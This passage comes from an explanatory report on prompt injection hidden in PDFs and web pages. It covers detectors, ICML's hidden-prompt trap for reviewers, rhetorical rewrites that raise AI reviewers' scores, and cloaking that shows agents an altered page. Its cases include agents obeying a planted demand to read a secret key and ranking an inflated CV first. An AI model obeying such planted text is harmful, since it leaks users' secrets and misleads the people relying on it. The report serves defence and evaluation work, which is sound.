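All of these were blunt requests. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried something milder in November 2026. He gave Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with five printed problems and asked for worked answers. The PDF also contained invisible text, including a request that the AI identify itself and a sixth problem like the others. Neither assistant complied with the odd requests, but both solved the sixth problem, even though both remarked that it was not on the printed page. With one run per assistant, this is only an illustration of what a filter can add. A filter would have removed the hidden problem before either assistant could use it.

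### Detectors built for documents

A filter like the one described for web pages, which checks only colour, size and position, would miss the doctored font because the text on the page is legible and of normal size. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares what software extracts with what a person can see. It first looks for passages that resemble any of a short list of known prompts, such as "do not highlight negatives". It then renders the part of the page containing each suspicious passage as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition, and flags any suspicious words that are missing from it. The method doesn't depend on how the text was hidden, and it doesn't flag a paper that openly quotes prompts.

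In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and trained a detector on both the extracted text and the drawing commands in each file. They compared it with Meta's PromptGuard detector, which received only the text.

| Detector | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint, on real documents | 113 of 113 | 3 of 3,257 (0.09%) |
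| CrackedPDFs detector, on generated PDFs | 971 of 973 | 78 of 1,946 (4.0%) |
| PromptGuard, on text from the same PDFs | 25% | About 2% |

PhantomLint's perfect score comes from a favourable test. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so its first step would probably miss hidden text that is worded differently, such as Howard's sixth problem. The harmless documents were the papers accepted at ICML 2025, and all three alarms the tool raised on them were false. The organisers had found a few real cases among those papers, so either their authors removed the hidden text before publication or the tool missed it.

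The CrackedPDFs detector was tested on one-page documents generated by a program, not real papers. Half of the harmless documents were matched to attacked ones, to keep the detector from relying on traces of how the researchers made the files. The published accuracy on these pairs implies that nearly all 78 false alarms came from the matched half, which puts the false alarm rate there at about 8%. The detector did worse than chance at telling an attacked file from its match when the instruction was an acrostic, spelled out by the first letters of other text.

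The false-alarm rate matters most when a flagged paper is penalized. ICML 2026 had roughly 25,000 submissions. A detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 papers. At PhantomLint's rate it would wrongly flag about 23, few enough for someone to check each file. If the conference only strips the hidden text before an AI system reads the paper, a false alarm does far less harm.

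Converting a PDF into input for a model sometimes removes hidden text. Keuper put a prompt in a PDF in black, white and tiny type and tested several tools on it. All of them read the black text. ChatGPT and the tools that extract a PDF's text also read the white and tiny versions, but Gemini's web service and a tool that works from page images did not. A hidden prompt therefore reaches fewer AI reviewers than a visible one.

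### The same trick used on reviewers

ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden prompts that only detect AI use, and in 2026 the conference inserted its own. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026), reviewers worked under one of two policies, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to accept the one that banned it. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, and added a hidden instruction to the PDF for any AI to include both phrases in its review.

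They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each one. The organisers put the chance of having wrongly flagged even a single review at 0.0001. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author who had to review in return for submitting the paper had broken the rule. Those papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers. (The post at first tied the papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.)

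These reviewers missed both the hidden instruction and the two phrases in their reviews. They could not have seen the instruction in the PDF without converting or searching the file. But the phrases were visible in reviews that they submitted as their own work, and 51 of them submitted the phrases in more than half of their reviews. The phrases may have been easy to overlook, as NeurIPS, which set the same trap later in 2026, used phrases as bland as "The claims of the paper". The share of reviewers who missed the phrases can't be calculated from these numbers, which exclude anyone who spotted and deleted them. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only the most careless users.

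The Transmitter reports that Sara Atito, an AI researcher, noticed the same prompt in all four NeurIPS papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. Auer objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship with reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it. The trap also won't catch a reviewer whose software strips hidden text, so a conference that wants both the trap and the stripping has to strip the authors' files before adding its own text.

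### Wording that breaks no rule

Removing hidden text does not stop an author from tailoring the visible text to an AI reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Its system got AI reviews of recent preprints, rewrote each paper in response, and repeated this for up to eight rounds, keeping a new version only if it did better. The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but could not change the data, figures, equations or results.

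Across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. One paper's score rose from 3 (reject) to 6 (weak accept) on the same evidence. The reviewer had complained that it used only two datasets, but after the rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength. Repositioning the paper against earlier work succeeded more often than polishing sentences or tables. Attempts to explain away a weakness were riskier, and in 31.6% of rounds the criticism became harsher.

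Much of this gain may come from ordinary revision. A simpler agent that repeatedly revised the whole paper, without trying to manipulate anyone, achieved more than half of the gain on the two Claude models. Keeping whichever version scores best can also make luck look like progress. In their survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish revision from manipulation by whether a change improves the work and its explanation or only the reviewer's reaction. They accept that the two are hard to separate, and that human reviewers respond to framing too.

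The effect was smaller and less consistent in a larger test that included newer reviewers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR submissions, most of which changed a single feature of the style, and had five models review them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Stressing the favourable comparisons in the results raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and by as much as 0.93 with one combination of rewriting and reviewing models. Bolder claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19, while more cautious claims lowered them by 0.35. Some combinations of rewriter and reviewer lowered the score, and the researchers conclude that rhetoric is not a universal way to trick an AI reviewer.

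Like the picnic email, these edits contain no hidden text or commands for a filter or detector to find. Yang and colleagues say that such edits break no current conference policy. They also note that AAAI 2026 has already officially tried AI-written reviews, so some authors now know in advance that a model will read their work. According to Wang and colleagues, evidence that this kind of wording has changed a real conference's decisions is still limited. When a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments, the gains levelled off at a score between 5.0 and 5.5 on the ICLR scale, where 5 is a borderline reject and 6 a borderline accept.

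## What removing hidden text achieves

Removing hidden text protects an AI reviewer from instructions in white text, but not from a paper whose authors reworded it to get a favorable review from a model. Filtering web pages and email also gives only partial protection, and a short formula roughly estimates how much the filter removes.

### A formula and three estimates

Let h be the share of attacks that use hidden text, c the share of those attacks that the filter catches, and s the share of blocked attackers who switch to visible text that works equally well. The filter reduces attacks by a fraction h × c × (1 − s).

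If 620 of 1,000 attacks use hidden text, a filter that catches 95% of those stops 589. If half of the blocked attackers then switch to visible text, about 295 attacks return, and the net reduction is about 29%.

The table shows the formula's results, with c at 0.95, for the shares that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, Unit 42 found in its telemetry, and the Perplexity team found in BrowseSafe++.

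| Collection | Hidden share (h) | Reduction if nobody switches | Reduction if half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the public web | 0.876 | 83% | 42% |
| Security company's telemetry | 0.62 | 59% | 29% |
| Benchmark from a deployed browser agent | 0.084 | 8% | 4% |

The 0.62 is an upper bound because it includes everything Unit 42 did not class as visible plain text. Some of the 10.6% it labelled "others" may have been visible. Counting only the five named concealment methods gives 0.52 and a reduction of 49%. The benchmark's share is low partly because its makers moved or dropped injections that did not show up in a screenshot.

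The value of 0.95 for c is an assumption. Detectors built for PDFs caught over 99% of hidden instructions, but on files that suited them. Web pages can be harder to check. The scam advertisement in which Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts used scripts to add some of its text after a delay, when a filter might already have finished. The scripts also drew some text on a canvas, an area of pixels with no text elements to inspect. If c were 0.80, the middle estimate would fall from 59% to 50%. The choice of s matters more, since a value of 0.5 halves every estimate.

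None of the three shares measures risk, because the researchers counted passages of text without weighting them by how often agents read or obey them, or by how much damage follows. The aims behind the injections also varied widely. In Unit 42's data, the most common was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

If an average visible attack does k times as much damage as an average hidden one, hidden attacks account for h / (h + k(1 − h)) of the damage, where h is the hidden share of attacks. With the web survey's value of h and k = 3, hidden attacks do 70% of the damage, and the filter prevents 67% of the total, compared with 83% when k = 1. With k = 10, it prevents 39%. The evidence on k is thin and conflicting. Visible text in ordinary paragraphs is harder for detectors to catch, which suggests a value above 1, but among Unit 42's numbered cases, all four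 attempts to make an agent spend money used concealment.

### Text that never reaches the model

Blocking text that the agent would not have received anyway should not count as a benefit of filtering. About half of the web survey's instances were in HTTP headers, which ordinary browser agents don't read. Of the remaining 7,500 instances, 5,596 (75%) were hidden, and the reduction from filtering falls from 83% to 71%.

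The next correction depends on how the agent reads the page. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test that shows which text survives conversion. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, each planted in a different way. He then asked the multi-agent system he runs at home about the bins.

| Where the instruction was | Did it reach the model? | Would a hidden-text filter remove it? |
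|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | Nothing left to remove |
| Description of an image | No | Nothing left to remove |
| Block that the styling switches off | Yes | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes |
| One-pixel element, marked as hidden from screen readers | Yes | Yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | No |

The text extractor had already dropped two of the five hidden instructions, because it kept only the text between tags and ignored the styling. A good filter would have removed three of the four instructions that arrived. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive a different set, which would include the image description but normally not the switched-off block or the one-pixel element.

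For an agent that works from extracted text, the relevant part of the web survey is therefore the instructions in page elements. Between 46% and 92% of those the researchers could still check were hidden, depending on how much legible text their test had wrongly counted as hidden. The formula then gives a reduction of 44% to 87%. Unit 42's figure needs a similar correction because 19.8% of its cases were in the attributes of HTML tags, which also hold image descriptions. If an extractor drops all of those cases, at most 53% of the rest are hidden, and the reduction is at most 50%.

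These figures count every attack that arrives, whether or not it succeeds. Saxton asked his question through three routes, including a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each gave the right price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. A filter would not have changed the outcome on that page. In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub test, stripping hidden comments made a difference to only one of the five models, a small one. A filter helps most with weaker models, which many companies use because they are cheap.

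### Attackers who switch

The three collections offer some clues about s, but its value can't be calculated from them because none has data on attackers both before and after a filter was introduced.

Many of the people who plant instructions don't seem to revise them. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their affected pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier, and 66% of those from a year earlier. The people who planted these injections probably won't notice that a filter blocks their text, so s may be close to zero for them. The figures overstate persistence somewhat, because the researchers started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and so missed any that had lost theirs. The pattern may also not hold for thieves, who have more reason than site owners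 to check whether an attack works.

BrowseSafe++ shows more variety. It labelled each live injection by type, placement and goal, and the number of combinations seen rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. But any growing collection turns up rare combinations, even if attacks aren't becoming more varied, and the rule that moved injections between placements makes this count less clear.

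When hidden text is removed, an attacker's alternatives depend on what they control. Someone who can only post comments has to write visible text. An email sender can write ordinary business prose, as Aim Labs did. Someone who runs a site can also keep the text from human visitors without hiding anything in the page.

### Pages that show agents something different

A web server can send one page to people and another to AI agents. Website owners have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show search engines a more flattering page than visitors see. Zychlinski (2025) applied it to agents in *A Whole New World*.

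The server first has to recognise the agent. Many agents identify themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request, and some companies publish the strings and network addresses that their agents use. Agents built on browser-automation software often set a browser flag that a page's scripts can read. Requests from a data centre or forms filled in instantly also suggest an agent. The server then sends the altered page to agents and the ordinary one to everyone else.

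Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built an internal website that showed people documentation for programmers. It showed agents a demand to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's machine, along with the command for reading the key. He tested this in the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. He doesn't report how many times he tried, and all three models date from 2025. The demand was plain text on the page the agent received, so a hidden-text filter would have had nothing to remove.

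A page altered for AI visitors can mislead a model without containing any instruction, so a detector that looks for commands would miss it. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, describes a test with five invented job candidates, each with a CV on a separate web page. The server gave AI visitors a version of one candidate's CV, Natalie Carter's, with inflated titles and added leadership claims. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the CVs that people see, as downloaded files, she scored 26 and came last. The other four scores did not change, so the altered CV almost certainly caused the difference.

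In the formula, c is zero for text like this. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that scanning the page sent to people can't reveal the attack, and that the agent can't tell the page was altered because it receives only the altered version.

A defender could fetch each page twice, once as the agent and once disguised as an ordinary visitor, and compare the two versions. That doubles the traffic and is difficult on pages behind a login. Many differences would also be harmless, because prices, advertisements and recommendations change between visits and some sites deliberately send agents a different format. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* found that 3.9% of the sites it scanned send a Markdown version to visitors that ask for one, which spares an agent the HTML markup. The comparison would therefore have to look for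 differences in meaning, which requires another model to read both versions.

Agents can also make themselves harder to recognise, and Zychlinski recommends varying the details that identify them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that at least six of the agents in its index already use code and network addresses designed to imitate human browsing. This makes cloaking harder, but it also leaves site owners with no good way to turn bots away, and many of the injections in the web survey came from owners who wanted to keep bots out.

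None of these sources shows how common agent-only pages are, and the surveys of archived pages could easily have missed them.

### Costs of the filter

Legitimate pages hide a lot of text that agents need. Vardanyan's browser agent has a hover tool because many menus and tooltips appear only when the pointer rests on an element. A filter that runs once, when the page loads, would delete the contents of every menu that isn't open yet. Running it again after each action would solve much of this problem. His system already gives the agent a fresh accessibility tree after each action, so the filter could run then.

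Labels for screen readers are harder to handle. In the form that Vardanyan analysed, a sighted visitor sees an asterisk beside the weight field, while the accessibility tree contains the words "Required question". Deleting text that a sighted person can't see would leave the agent with only the asterisk, but keeping all such labels would let attackers put instructions in them. In BrowseSafe++, 136 injections are categorized as placed in image descriptions or screen-reader text. One compromise is to keep short labels attached to buttons and fields and drop long ones, which a button rarely needs, though a short label can still mislead an agent.

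A filter also deletes hidden messages that site owners wrote to protect themselves. The web survey found thousands of requests not to reuse material and thousands of tests meant to expose bots, many of them hidden. An agent with a filter would miss the hidden requests and pass the hidden tests, which its user may welcome but an employer who set such a test would not.

### Benefits of the filter

The check for hidden text takes little compute because it runs in the browser engine that many agents already use and needs no call to a language model. It also works in any language.

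Removing hidden text also stops the crude, copied attacks that make up much of the prompt injection on the open web. On forums and review sites, it forces the remaining attackers to use visible text, which a moderator may notice.

A page that hides an instruction to AI systems, for example in one-pixel type, is much more suspicious than one that shows it, because people with an honest message often write it openly. Unit 42's article begins with a visible note asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Saxton found two more visible messages among the sources he assessed for his own search system, one in a readme and one in a company's technical documentation, which told any AI to fetch an index file first.

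A filter should report the hidden text it finds. The scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts sold military-style glasses using a false discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text was meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. If a filter deleted that text silently, the reviewing model would see an ordinary advertisement with good comments. If the filter also reported 24 hidden instructions to approve the page, the model or a person could reject it on that basis alone. The same applies to the October phishing emails that combined a hidden instruction with an invented reply chain.

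Nearly every site has hidden text, so reporting all of it would make the useful warnings hard to find. An alarm must flag text only if it is hidden and also addresses an AI system or gives a command. PhantomLint, the document checker, combines two tests in this way and wrongly flagged about one paper in a thousand. A visibility filter can delete hidden text whatever it says, but an alarm that also checks wording will miss hidden text that reads like normal content.

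### What browser and assistant makers do

The companies that make these products mostly describe defences that apply whether or not a person could see the text. Examples are Perplexity's classifier, Microsoft's changes to Copilot after EchoLeak and OpenAI's check on outgoing data.

Anthropic reported figures for hidden attacks in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), when it began testing an extension that lets Claude operate the browser. New safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% across 123 test cases. On a separate set of four attack types aimed at browsers, including invisible form fields and text in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. The safeguards were not just a hidden-text filter, and the models have improved greatly since, but the results suggest that a developer can block attacks from known hiding places fairly completely while other injections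 still get through.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Google, December 2025) describes a different approach, in which a second model reviews each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the contents of the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read from and act on during a task, and asks the user before steps such as payments.

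Unit 42, part of a security company that sells prompt injection detectors, recommends that detectors assess both the intent of a prompt and whether people can see it.

### Defences that ignore visibility

Developers can mark untrusted text and instruct the model never to obey it. Microsoft researchers proposed an early version, called spotlighting, in 2024. In one variant, a program inserts a special character between all the words of a web page or email. In the researchers' tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. It marks hidden white text and visible headlines in the same way.

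Those attacks were not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including spotlighting, several detectors and models trained to resist injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

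Training has since made the strongest models noticeably better at resisting prompt injections, but repeatedly revised injections still succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on about three in ten of the Perplexity team's tasks. Training can also backfire, as it did with Meta's SecAlign.

A third approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey planted instructions and to limit what it can do afterwards. Saxton allows only one part of his system to read web pages, and gives that part read-only tools. As a backup, a small program checks every tool call before it runs. If that part has read a page and then tries to write a file, send something or run a command, the program cancels the call. He tests this rule by replaying recorded tool calls after every change to the settings. His agents had refused all the planted instructions by themselves, but he doesn't rely on that, because the next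 page will have different wording.

Vardanyan recommends similar limits for commercial agents. He would give an agent that summarises pages no tools for clicking or typing, and let one that updates sales records connect only to the two sites it needs. Code would block clicks on buttons with words such as "delete" or "transfer" unless the user confirms. He considers a 90% reduction in risk insufficient for agents that handle sensitive data, and the most favourable estimate for the filter here is 87%. But a list of permitted sites would not have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the agent read the private repositories and published their contents on the same site, GitHub.

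Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns this idea into a general rule: unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The agent that summarised a hotel's page and then forwarded the user's email has all three. Taking away its access to the mailbox, or its ability to send anything, would stop that attack however the instruction was worded and whether or not anybody could see it. Not every pair is safe, though. An agent that reads strangers' comments and can publish software could still do a great deal of harm without access to private data.

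*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that allows an agent more freedom by tracking where each piece of data came from. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs to extract something from an email or a page, such as an address, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The software that runs the program records the source of every value and checks it against a set of rules before each action. For example, a rule might forbid sending a customer list to an address that came from an outsider's email. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

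CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough detail to write the program in advance. The picnic organiser's request to take care of anything outstanding would be difficult to handle, because the steps depend on what the emails say. Letting the emails determine the steps would give the sender the influence that CaMeL is meant to remove.

Limits on actions also do little against an attacker who only wants the agent to give a wrong answer. In the Perplexity team's adaptive tests, attacks of that kind succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks and against GPT-5.5 on 81%, compared with 8% and 29% for attacks that changed something in the user's account. In SPLX's test, the harm from the false CV came through a score, without any action by the agent. One of the instructions Saxton planted was to tell him that his bin subscription was free. His rule against writing, sending and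 running commands would not have stopped an assistant from repeating that, but a hidden-text filter would have if the instruction was one of the hidden ones.
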